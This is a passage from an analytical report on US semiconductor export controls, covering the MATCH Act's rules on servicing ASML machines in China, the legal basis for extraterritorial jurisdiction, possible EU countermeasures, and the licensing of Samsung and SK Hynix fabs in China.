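The argument that foreign toolmakers have consented to US jurisdiction works fairly well when a toolmaker has bought American software and accepted restrictions on its use. It works badly for a €50 controller chip bought from a Taiwanese fab that had bought an etching machine from an American company, perhaps ten years earlier, because the toolmaker never agreed to any American conditions. Critics also object that goods have no nationality in international law, so a part cannot make a Dutch machine American.

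Washington could instead justify its jurisdiction as self-defence. States may punish some acts abroad that threaten their security, such as espionage or forging their currency, and many accept jurisdiction over foreign acts with serious effects at home. But a chipmaking machine sold to China harms the United States only if the buyer makes advanced chips with it and those chips strengthen China's armed forces, a much less direct effect than in the usual cases.

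American lawyers can also cite the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states may generally apply their laws to events abroad unless a specific rule forbids it. How far that still holds is disputed, and no international court has ruled on export controls like these. The objection to US jurisdiction seems stronger than the American argument when a tool's only link to the United States is a foreign-made chip, and weaker when the toolmaker itself uses American technology under licence.

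### The Siberian pipeline

The closest precedent dates from 1982. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. European manufacturers had already signed contracts to supply turbines based on General Electric designs.

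The European Community protested that the extension broke international law. The British and French governments ordered firms to deliver anyway, and the United States then cut several of those firms off from American oil and gas equipment.

Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, refused to deliver seismic instruments to a French buyer because they were going to the Soviet Union. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them, finding that none of the accepted grounds for jurisdiction justified the American ban. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, after less than five months, and said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. France denied being part of any agreement.

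The case is a bad precedent for Washington, particularly in the Netherlands, although a lower court decided it in urgent proceedings. The political comparison is weaker, because European governments wanted the pipeline and its gas, whereas the Dutch government today shares some of Washington's worries about China and already restricts exports of ASML's most advanced machines. It therefore has less reason to order ASML to defy an American rule.

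If it did, ASML would face conflicting demands from two governments. Under the American regulations, compliance does not release a firm from its duties under foreign law. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it would have to be extended to cover these controls.

### Removing US technology, and enforcing the claim

The two rules on goods give toolmakers different reasons to redesign. Under the 25% threshold, a firm whose tool has 30% American content can escape control by replacing a few expensive parts. Under the product rule, the tool stays covered if it contains even one chip from a fab with American equipment, even if the firm has replaced 99% of the American content. To avoid that rule, a toolmaker would need chips from a fab without American deposition, etching or inspection machines, and would have to prove it. Hardly any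 such fabs exist, and the first ones are likely to be in China. Complete removal is therefore unrealistic for the next few years, and partial removal protects a firm only if Washington relies on the older 25% threshold.

American officials can't seize a machine in a Dutch factory, so enforcement depends on what the seller has to lose in the United States. BIS can fine a firm with American assets and bar others from supplying the firm with US goods. In 2023 Seagate, a disk-drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei foreign-made drives in breach of the product rule. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by Payne and Sivakumar, describes a more aggressive phase of enforcement against toolmakers, including a settlement by Applied Materials and closer attention to foreign assembly. Both companies are run from the United States, so their cases are weak evidence of how a dispute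 with ASML would go if the Dutch government took its side.

ASML is still exposed because it makes light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego and sells to American chipmakers. BIS can also act without publishing a new rule. Since January 2025, its regulations have expressly allowed it to notify a single firm that the product rules cover its foreign-made tools. It can do this orally if it follows up with a letter within two working days.

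Washington's legally safest option is to control the parts instead of the finished machine. It could let American light sources go to the Netherlands only on condition that ASML does not put them in machines for China. Few lawyers would dispute US jurisdiction, because the restriction would apply to an export from American soil. The restriction would also be easier to enforce, since BIS could stop the next shipment of parts if ASML broke the condition.

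## Servicing machines already in China, and the MATCH Act

Washington can also target machines that Chinese fabs already own, because a lithography machine needs parts and skilled maintenance for as long as it runs. American toolmakers have had to withhold service from advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers mostly have not had to, and the MATCH Act would give their governments a deadline to require it. In early December 2026 the bill was close to being added to the annual US defence bill, despite strong Dutch objections.

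### What service includes, and what happens without it

The bill defines servicing broadly. It includes installation, calibration, repair, refurbishment, testing and software updates, whether done on site or remotely, as well as training, process adjustments and maintenance advice. Under this definition, an ASML engineer in the Netherlands who talks a customer in Shanghai through a fault by telephone would be servicing the machine.

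Calibration matters most for advanced chips because multiple patterning depends on accurate overlay. A machine drifts as its parts warm up, wear and get dirty, so without servicing it could become useless for 7 nm chips while still making 28 nm chips well enough to sell.

Other parts simply wear out. The laser in an immersion machine fires about 6,000 pulses a second, and its gas chamber lasts for some tens of billions of pulses. If a chamber lasts 40 billion pulses and the laser fires a third of the time, the fab needs a new one after:

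40 billion / (6,000 × 1/3 × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 231 days

There is no good public evidence on how long a whole fleet of machines would last without ASML's parts and servicing. The machines wouldn't stop on the day ASML left, because fabs have their own maintenance staff and can strip some machines to keep others going. Suppose a fab has 20 machines, each of which uses up one laser chamber a year, and the installed chambers are on average half worn, leaving ten machine-years of use. With ten spare chambers, the fab has 20 machine-years in all, enough to run every machine for one year or half of them for two. With 50 spares, it could run every machine for three years. How soon a cut-off hurt would therefore depend largely on stocks of parts, and a law that gives months of warning lets fabs build them up.

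The number of ASML machines in China is uncertain. Shen Bo, who heads the company's Chinese business, said in November 2023 that nearly 1,400 lithography and measuring machines were installed there. Most are older types that do not use immersion. ASML sold 81 immersion machines worldwide in 2022, 125 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, according to its annual reports. The House Select Committee on the CCP calculated China's shares of those sales, which imply that about 167 of the machines went there over the three years. A ban on new sales would not affect machines already installed.

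### Who may service what now

Within days of the US persons rule of October 2022, American toolmakers pulled engineers out of several fabs in China, and ASML told its staff in the United States to stop supporting customers there. BIS exempted employees of allied firms in 2023, so ASML can use American engineers again. Lam, an American company, still can't send a Malaysian engineer in place of an American one without a licence, because the rule covers the company as well as its staff.

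BIS can also require a licence for American spare parts, such as those for the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego, even when they ship from the Netherlands.

ASML needs a Dutch licence to export listed technology, software and upgrades, but there is no general licence requirement for ordinary repair work. EU law controls technical assistance mainly when it would support weapons programmes or certain military uses. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned not to renew some of ASML's licences to provide service and parts in China when they expired that December. But in 2026 ChinaTalk found that the Netherlands still allowed servicing, as did Japan, whose law works in a similar way.

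### The case for a cut-off

The best argument for stopping service is that it is the only measure that affects machines already in China. Even a perfect ban on new machines would leave Chinese fabs with the equipment they stockpiled between 2022 and 2024. Withdrawing service could start to reduce their output within a year or two.

The bill's sponsors also want equal treatment for American companies. Under current rules, Tokyo Electron can maintain an etching machine in a fab that Lam's engineers may not enter. This gives the fab a good reason to buy its next machine from Tokyo Electron too, if it legally can. The United States has asked the Dutch government to restrict service since at least April 2024, so the sponsors can fairly argue that persuasion has had enough time to work.

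There are serious objections to cutting off service. It would break contracts, and customers in other countries might wonder whether ASML would abandon them too if Washington asked. The risk to customers' trust is probably smaller than it sounds, since American toolmakers abandoned some Chinese customers in 2022 and their total sales to China still rose over the next two years.

A ban on servicing would also leave ASML and the Dutch government with less information about the machines. Engineers who visit a fab can see whether a machine has moved and, to some extent, what it is making. The Dutch government has cited their presence to reassure parliament about resale. But ASML's engineers were in China while SMIC developed its 7 nm lines, so their visits are better at detecting misuse than preventing it. A licensing system could preserve this source of information if officials granted some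 licences.

ASML's main objection is that restrictions help its Chinese competitors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on sales would only make them develop their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The same argument applies to service. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, Chinese repair firms would gain hundreds of customers who urgently needed them, and would learn from every machine they took apart. But China is already spending heavily to replace ASML, and its toolmakers still sell very few lithography machines. Repairing an alignment sensor is also much easier than making the lenses. A cut-off would probably create a capable Chinese repair industry some years before it created a competitor to ASML.

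A cut-off could also make memory chips more expensive. CXMT and YMTC, two of the bill's main targets, make memory, which is already scarce because of AI data centres. If, for example, the cut-off removed 4% of the world's DRAM supply, and a 10% price rise reduced demand by 2%, the price would have to rise by about 20% for demand to match supply. Buyers everywhere would pay the higher price, while Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron would gain.

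These objections count more against a total ban than against a licence requirement. With licences, officials could allow repairs at a fab that makes chips for cars and refuse them at one that makes AI processors. But the same immersion machine can make both kinds of chip, and a fab wouldn't need a second licence to switch a repaired machine from one to the other.

### The April bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the text of the April bill, would first give officials 60 days to list the tools and fabs it covers. The list would include tools that China and other "countries of concern" can't make in large numbers at the market leader's quality. Every immersion DUV machine would be listed automatically, regardless of its overlay accuracy, as would some etching and deposition tools.

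American diplomats would meanwhile ask each allied supplier country to ban these tools throughout China and to refuse all exports and servicing for the covered fabs. After 150 days, officials would have to certify that every supplier country had done so or name those that had not. BIS would have to impose the controls itself for the countries they named. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

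The bill expresses the opinion that 15 Chinese companies deserve comprehensive controls: five chipmakers (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) and ten toolmakers. Its binding definition of a covered fab is broader, including the five chipmakers, every Chinese toolmaker and any company with a joint venture or research agreement with one of them. Since Chinese fabs commonly help Chinese toolmakers test new machines, a fab that made only older types of chips could easily fall under the ban.

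The bill would cover foreign machines through the content and product rules BIS already uses, with the threshold for American content set at zero.

### The House committee's substitute

Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a replacement text in the House Foreign Affairs Committee later in April. It is milder in several ways but keeps the zero threshold for American content and the bill's expiry after five years.

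| | April bill | House committee substitute | Compromise reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Licences for tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required | US permission required |
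| Chinese companies covered whatever they make | SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC, all toolmakers and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US controls already applied, and all toolmakers | Not reported |
| American content threshold | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years | Not reported |

The substitute would give an ally with a full extension 300 days, up from 240 under the April bill, but the extra time may make little difference. The Dutch government could list more tools within either period. Controlling repair work could take longer, because Dutch rules now mainly cover goods, software and technology.

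The substitute's change on servicing is more important, but the text isn't entirely clear. One clause only requires a licence for servicing. Another requires officials to certify that applications for service are reviewed "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to tools, or only that allies and the United States should treat applications alike. A third clause calls for controls "prohibiting" exports of all covered items to the restricted fabs. Read literally, that would block spare parts even for repairs BIS had allowed. BIS could probably write its rule to license both, but ASML wouldn't know until BIS issued it.

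Under the substitute's definition of countrywide controls, ASML would also need a licence to service a covered machine anywhere in China, not only at advanced fabs. Both texts make an exception for existing fabs whose owners are based outside China, which mainly helps Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

An ally could satisfy either version with different rules that had "the same practical effect". The Dutch and Japanese governments could therefore keep laws that don't mention China, but officials would judge those governments by the licences they granted. Under the substitute, if an ally complied and then became more lenient in practice, the United States would have to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding out.

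Baumgartner's text also protects American toolmakers. Officials could not use the extension in a way that harmed the toolmakers' technological lead over allied competitors, and the act could not be read as an order to restrict American firms alone. Both versions direct officials to consider what incentives might persuade allies, but neither provides any incentives.

### From a separate bill to the defence bill

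Few export-control bills pass on their own, so supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the NDAA. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on one text.

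The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, so its chairman, Tim Scott, could have kept the three bills out of the defense bill. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, also backs all three.

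Faisal describes a compromise that combines the April bill's 150 days with a softer rule on service. ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than facing an outright ban. This is close to the House substitute, although its effect would depend largely on how often BIS granted permission. If BIS applied a presumption of denial, the rule would differ little from a ban for ASML.

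As of 4 December negotiators had not released the defence bill, so these terms could still change. Both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it. The 150 days would run from the signature, so if the president signed on 31 December, allies would have until 30 May 2027. If negotiators dropped the MATCH Act, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the Congress that meets in January.

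Stanciuc reported that the MATCH Act gained support in Washington after allegations of Chinese spying connected to Nvidia, the AI chip designer. The allegations had little to do with lithography, but they helped the bill because they made it a good time to be tough on chips in general, and the legislation was ready.

### Dutch and European opposition

The Dutch cabinet objects mainly to letting Congress decide what a Dutch company may do in China. NL Times reported that by June the cabinet had already sent ministers to Washington twice in a short period. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". During a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said the government was working to stop the bill from passing, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026).

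The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). His warning fits the April text fairly well because of that text's clause on partners. But under the House substitute, ASML could still sell older machines to many Chinese fabs and supply the foreign-owned ones. It would nonetheless lose substantial sales, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion is at risk.

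Sjoerdsma also argues that the bill would endanger cooperation that already works. The Dutch government has repeatedly tightened its own controls, often at Washington's request, and it shares information on sensitive buyers. If Congress overrides it, Dutch ministers will find it harder to defend the next request at home. This argument is strong about the long run but weaker on servicing, where the Dutch government has not agreed to a general restriction despite more than two years of American requests.

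The Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing to Congress. It had called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026), which leaves room for a milder one. In the letter, parliament argued that the United States risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML uses its profits to develop the next generation of EUV machines, on which American chip designers depend. Losing enough sales in China could therefore eventually slow progress in the West too, although ASML currently has plenty of customers elsewhere.

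On 30 November Sjoerdsma raised the matter at a meeting of EU trade ministers. He said afterwards that large member states saw it as a common European problem and that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wanted the bill withdrawn. Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026) reported that the ministers had discussed a joint response in case the bill passed, but Sjoerdsma wouldn't name any measures. He also spoke to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who has no vote in Congress, and thought Greer felt some responsibility for avoiding an accident.

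Prime Minister Rob Jetten then raised the bill with French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. On 4 December, a day after Scott's announcement, Jetten said the cabinet would follow parliament and send Congress its own letter (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). By then the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the bill, so the Dutch were more likely to soften its terms than to stop it.

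### What the EU could do in return

The EU has two laws that might apply. The older, the 1996 blocking statute, forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could extend it to the MATCH Act by a delegated act. European courts would then refuse to enforce American penalties under the MATCH Act, and a company that lost money because of that law could sue for compensation.

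Applying the EU's blocking statute to the American rule could make matters worse for ASML, because the company would have to break either American or European law. The Commission can excuse a company that would suffer serious harm, and ASML would have a strong case, but an excused company would follow the American rule. The EU extended the statute to cover the sanctions that the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

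In a 2021 case about an Iranian bank and a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the EU's ban on complying with certain American laws applies even when no American authority has specifically ordered a company to comply. It also told national courts to weigh the losses the company might suffer in the United States. ASML could use that instruction to justify withdrawing service, which the Dutch government wants to avoid.

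The statute also can't touch a restriction on the American parts themselves, because no European law could make ASML's San Diego plant ship them.

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act fits this description closely, since it sets a deadline for allies to change their laws and specifies what happens if they don't. The US government would reply that it is protecting its security by controlling its own technology.

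The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and the member states then have about eight to ten weeks to decide whether there is coercion. They need a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the population, so large countries' support matters. The EU must then try to negotiate. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, restrict American companies' access to public contracts or services markets, or limit exports. The investigation and decision alone could take about 180 days, longer than the 150 days in the reported compromise. The Commission could start earlier, since a threat of coercion is enough.

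This instrument could help ASML only by persuading US officials to change their position. European tariffs on American goods would not themselves allow ASML to repair a machine in Shanghai. The most powerful threat would be to limit exports of EUV machines to American chipmakers, but that would also hurt ASML and European companies that buy American AI chips.

The Dutch government could protect ASML more directly by requiring its own licences for servicing. It could then approve repairs at ordinary fabs, refuse them at the most advanced ones and argue that its policy had the same practical effect as the American one. It would be accepting part of a demand it has called unacceptable, but it would keep control of the decisions for as long as the US government accepted the results.

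## Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China

The Dutch and Japanese governments worry mostly about what their toolmakers can sell, while South Korea's biggest chip companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, buy chipmaking equipment. The two companies make much of their memory in three Chinese fabs that need a steady supply of American machines and parts. BIS can cut off that supply without asking Seoul to change any law. Since the end of 2025, BIS has allowed in enough equipment to keep the fabs running but has said it won't help them expand or move to newer technology.

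### The plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian

Samsung's fab in Xi'an makes NAND flash, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy the Dalian fab and a storage-drive business from Intel for $9 billion, and completed the purchase in 2025. Its California subsidiary, Solidigm, runs the storage-drive business and depends heavily on the Dalian fab. All three fabs make chips that count as advanced under the October 2022 rules.

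Neither company publishes its output by plant. Particle.news' *U.S. Pulls Chip-Tool Waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix in China* puts Xi'an's share of Samsung's NAND output at roughly 35–40%. Samsung sells about a third of the world's NAND, so Xi'an probably makes around an eighth of the world total. Press estimates for SK Hynix vary more, with Wuxi making about 40% of the company's DRAM and Dalian making 20% to 40% of its NAND.

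None of these fabs can get EUV machines. This hardly affects NAND, which chipmakers improve by stacking more layers of memory cells with deposition and etching tools. It is a bigger problem for DRAM, and SK Hynix has reportedly planned to ship half-finished wafers from Wuxi to South Korea for the EUV step and then back.

### The permissions since 2022

| Period | Permission | American goods covered | How far ahead a firm could plan |
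|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year exemption | Controlled tools for the existing fabs | Orders that would arrive within the year |
| October 2023 to 30 December 2025 | Wider validated end user status | Everything under US jurisdiction except EUV equipment, for Xi'an and Wuxi | Several years, including new generations of memory |
| 2026 | Annual licences | Certain tools, in limited quantities | One year of upkeep |
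| 2027 | Under negotiation in November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The one-year exemption spared the companies from applying for a licence for each shipment, but it was too short for major projects. If Samsung ordered a machine four months into the exemption and delivery took nine months, the machine would arrive a month after the exemption ended.

A validated end user is a foreign site that BIS has cleared in advance, so its suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. SK Hynix had held this status in Wuxi since 2010 and Samsung in Xi'an since 2013. The October 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) extended the status to all items under US jurisdiction except EUV equipment, as long as Samsung used them for NAND and SK Hynix for DRAM. It also lifted the restrictions on help from US persons.

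The companies had to accept conditions in return. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), validated end users may use the goods only for civil purposes, must get US approval of their customers, and must meet requirements on technology protection and roadmaps. The roadmap requirements may have let Washington partly impose the cap on Chinese production that Estevez had suggested that February. But the status had no expiry date, and Samsung reportedly began to move its Xi'an factory from 128-layer to 236-layer NAND.

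On 29 August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw validated end-user status from both companies. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed all three fabs from the list on 31 December, including Dalian, which was still listed under Intel's name. BIS called the arrangement a loophole and pointed out that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. It expected the change to bring 1,000 extra licence applications a year. According to a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, the fabs would need licences even for controlled items from their parent companies.

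BIS gave the companies annual licences, each covering many shipments. It reportedly approved the first ones about a day before the old status ended. The licences limit how many machines each fab can receive, so the companies have to predict a year ahead what will wear out. Suppose a fab has 100 etching machines and each independently has a 10% chance of needing replacement during the year. The fab will need ten new machines on average, but a quota of ten would be too small about 42% of the time. To be 96% sure of having enough, it would need a quota of 15. The company therefore has a legitimate reason to request more machines than it expects to use, but BIS has reason to suspect that the extra five are for expansion.

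SK Hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027 in early November 2026, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). Little is public about Samsung's permits for that year.

### Running, upgrading and expanding

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) says BIS intends to grant licences for operating existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. The announcement doesn't define these terms, and they overlap. For example, if an old machine breaks and its maker no longer sells that model, the replacement that keeps the fab operating may also expand its capacity by processing 15% more wafers an hour.

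Upgrading and expanding are especially hard to separate in NAND. Suppose a fab processes 100,000 wafers a month with 176 layers of memory cells and switches to 286 layers. Each wafer now holds about 1.6 times as much data, but takes longer to make, so the fab's output falls to 75,000 wafers. In terms of the old wafers, its output of memory is:

75,000 × 286 / 176 ≈ 122,000

The fab makes 25% fewer wafers but 22% more memory, so whether an official would see a contraction or an expansion depends on which of the two they count.

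Samsung and SK Hynix are nevertheless spending more on equipment through 2027 to upgrade existing lines at their Chinese NAND plants, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). They may be using American tools they received before the revocation, or BIS may be applying its policy less strictly than it announced. They may also be buying from other countries. Tokyo Electron, for example, can ship from Japan without an American licence, so a strict limit on American tools could create the same backfill in Korean-owned fabs as in Chinese ones.

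### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

The clearest test of BIS's policy is SK Hynix's second plant in Dalian, which has an empty cleanroom, the filtered space that houses a fab's machines. SK Hynix wants to install American tools there to make more NAND, partly to help pay for new fabs in the United States. Solidigm had planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion in the long run. It made the project conditional on American approval for Dalian, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

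Unnamed sources said in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) that Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. At an early meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, seemed excited about the New York plants. But in late October Kessler still didn't want to let in more American tools for expansion or upgrades, although the department had not formally refused. SK Hynix also needed the Treasury to waive its restrictions on investment in China. The Treasury said it would wait to see what the Commerce Department did.

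On 3 December Solidigm told New York officials that it was dropping its planned chip plant near Utica, and it gave up its option to lease the land, according to *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (China Money Network, 2026). The Dalian licences had still not been granted on 4 December. *Solidigm won't build chip plant Near Utica* (Gorbman, 2026) reported that local officials had hoped for several thousand jobs.

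SK Hynix argues that BIS should allow the tools because the cleanroom already exists. This is a weak argument under the 2025 policy, which refuses licences to "expand capacity" whether or not the company needs a new building. Filling the cleanroom with machines would increase what the site can produce. SK Hynix's better argument is that the United States would gain two large NAND plants in return for extra Korean-owned production in China. But the Chinese output would come years before the American output, and Washington would have little hold over SK Hynix if the company later delayed the New York plants. A licence that released the Dalian tools in stages as construction advanced in New York could have reduced this risk.

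The missing licences were probably not the only reason for the cancellation. One of Reuters' sources also blamed a slowdown in the NAND market. NAND prices fell in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix had already shelved a US listing of Solidigm that could have raised money for the plants, and a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year. SK Hynix might have postponed the project even with the licences, but it had little reason to take the risk without them.

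### The CHIPS Act guardrails

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offers subsidies for chipmaking in the United States, and companies that accept them must limit their expansion in China. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) stresses that these limits, usually called guardrails, are separate from export controls and that companies must comply with both.

NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the final rule from the agency that runs the programme, applies the expansion limits for ten years from the date of an award. The limits cover countries "of concern", including China, and bind other companies in the recipient's group, so an award for a fab in Texas restricts Samsung's expansion in Xi'an.

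| Fab in China | Limit on expansion |
|---|---|
| Existing fab, advanced chips | New cleanrooms, lines or other space may add up to 5% to its capacity |
| Existing fab, older chips | They may add up to 10% |
| New fab, advanced chips | Not allowed |
| New fab, older chips | Allowed if at least 85% of its output goes into products used in China |

For memory, "older" means DRAM with a half-pitch above 18 nm and NAND with fewer than 128 layers. For logic chips, it means 28 nm or older. A company must notify the Commerce Department before a significant expansion, even if it thinks one of the exceptions applies. NIST clarified in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding; Revised Definition* that building a new fab also counts as expansion.

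Recipients also may not knowingly research technology that raises national security concerns jointly with Chinese entities of concern, or license such technology to them. This limit lasts for the term of the award, which can be longer or shorter than ten years. NIST made exceptions for work inside the same company, technical standards, customer service and the outsourcing of packaging. It refused to exempt joint work between toolmakers and their suppliers, because such work could help China make advanced chips. Samsung could probably buy and test a Chinese etching machine, but developing one with its Chinese maker would be much riskier.

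If a company breaks the rules, the Commerce Department can recover the whole award with interest or accept a weaker remedy, such as an agreement that reduces the security risk.

Suppose a company that has accepted an award owns an advanced NAND fab in China with a capacity of 200,000 wafers a month. It considers two plans:

- It replaces tools in the existing cleanroom to make NAND with more layers. Capacity falls to 160,000 wafers a month, although each wafer holds more data. This complies with the guardrails.
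- It adds a production line for 12,000 wafers a month. Capacity rises by 6%, which is over the 5% limit, so the company could lose its entire award. Splitting the line into two additions of 6,000 wafers would not help, because the limit applies to the total.

The first plan would still need export licences for any American tools, and BIS has said it doesn't intend to license upgrades. The guardrails therefore restrict upgrades less than the export policy does. They may also restrict expansion at Dalian less. NIST lets some fabs still under construction count as existing ones, and each company's agreement sets the baseline capacity for measuring its expansion. If SK Hynix's agreement included the planned capacity of the second Dalian plant, filling the cleanroom could comply with the guardrails even though BIS sees it as expansion.

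In December 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Samsung up to $4.745 billion for its fabs in Texas, and SK Hynix up to $458 million, plus up to $500 million in loans, for a chip-packaging plant in Indiana. The threat of having to repay these grants should deter Samsung more than SK Hynix, whose grant is only about 1% of what Solidigm had planned to spend in New York. The need for an export licence constrains SK Hynix more than the threat of repayment does.

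### What the restrictions cost the Korean companies

In 2023, the Korean press estimated that Samsung had invested about 33 trillion won in its Chinese plants and SK Hynix about 35 trillion won, or roughly $25 billion each. The fabs still earn revenue, so the companies haven't lost this money, but the plants' future depends on BIS. On the first trading day after the revocation announcement, SK Hynix's shares fell by nearly 5% and Samsung's by about 3%.

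The main long-term harm is that a fab that can't upgrade becomes less competitive. If other NAND makers cut their cost per unit of memory by 15% a year and a frozen fab's costs stay the same, competitors will be making memory for 39% less after three years. The frozen fab might still be profitable in a shortage, but it would be among the first to lose money in a glut. If TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is right, the restrictions will therefore cost Samsung and SK Hynix more.

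So far the AI boom has hidden much of this damage. Nam describes SK Hynix's earnings as record-breaking, but the company would probably have earned even more during the NAND shortage if its Dalian plant had been larger. There is no good public estimate of how much more.

Samsung and SK Hynix are also preparing for tighter rules. The Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews reported in August 2026 that they had tested Chinese chipmaking tools, which cost 20–30% less than Western ones. A month earlier, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) reported that the companies were gradually replacing some Chinese-made tools with South Korean, American and other ones. Both reports could be true if the companies want Chinese tools as a backup for their Chinese fabs and fewer Chinese suppliers elsewhere. Maintaining two sets of suppliers would add costs.

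### Seoul's bargaining position

South Korea did well in the first round of talks. In November 2022 the South Korean and US governments announced a joint working group on export controls, and BIS credited these consultations when it widened the companies' validated end user status a year later. Estevez presented the decision as a sign of partnership with Seoul.

The South Korean government had less success with the guardrails. It reportedly asked NIST to let recipients expand advanced fabs by 10% instead of 5%. NIST kept the 5% limit, although it dropped a proposed $100,000 threshold for defining significant transactions.

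The 2025 revocation came four days after President Lee Jae-myung met President Trump in Washington. BIS's announcement didn't mention South Korea. The annual licences lessened the revocation's effect, but Seoul now has to take up the issue with Washington again every year, alongside their tariff deal and other disputes.

The Dutch and Japanese governments could offer Washington controls on tools that Chinese fabs badly needed. South Korea has fewer such tools to restrict, so it relies more on what its chipmakers can offer, mainly investment in the United States and memory for American AI companies. The Dalian talks suggest that even a $45 billion investment may not secure an exception. Seoul also did not make the offer easier to finance, as SK Hynix shelved Solidigm's US listing after South Korean authorities raised concerns about the interests of SK Hynix's shareholders.

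Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment it wants. Lee also notes that Chinese state media are using this to urge the companies to resist. This is a fair criticism of the Dalian negotiations, in which US officials encouraged the investment but withheld the licences it depended on. It is a less persuasive argument against the policy, because BIS had announced in August 2025 that it would not support expansion.

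### Whether the limits help CXMT and YMTC

Critics argue that restricting Korean fabs in China helps Chinese competitors, above all YMTC in NAND and CXMT in DRAM. Liang and Chen made this point soon after the revocation in *Samsung and SK Hynix VEU exemption revocation opens door for Micron*, and expected the American company Micron to benefit too. If Xi'an stops growing while demand for memory rises by 20% a year, after two years other fabs will have to supply an extra 44% of Xi'an's current output, or about 5% of today's world NAND market. YMTC is well placed to win Chinese customers, and could spend the revenue on more capacity. Chinese toolmakers would also gain if Samsung and SK Hynix began buying from them, since use in a leading company's fab is one of the best ways to improve a machine.

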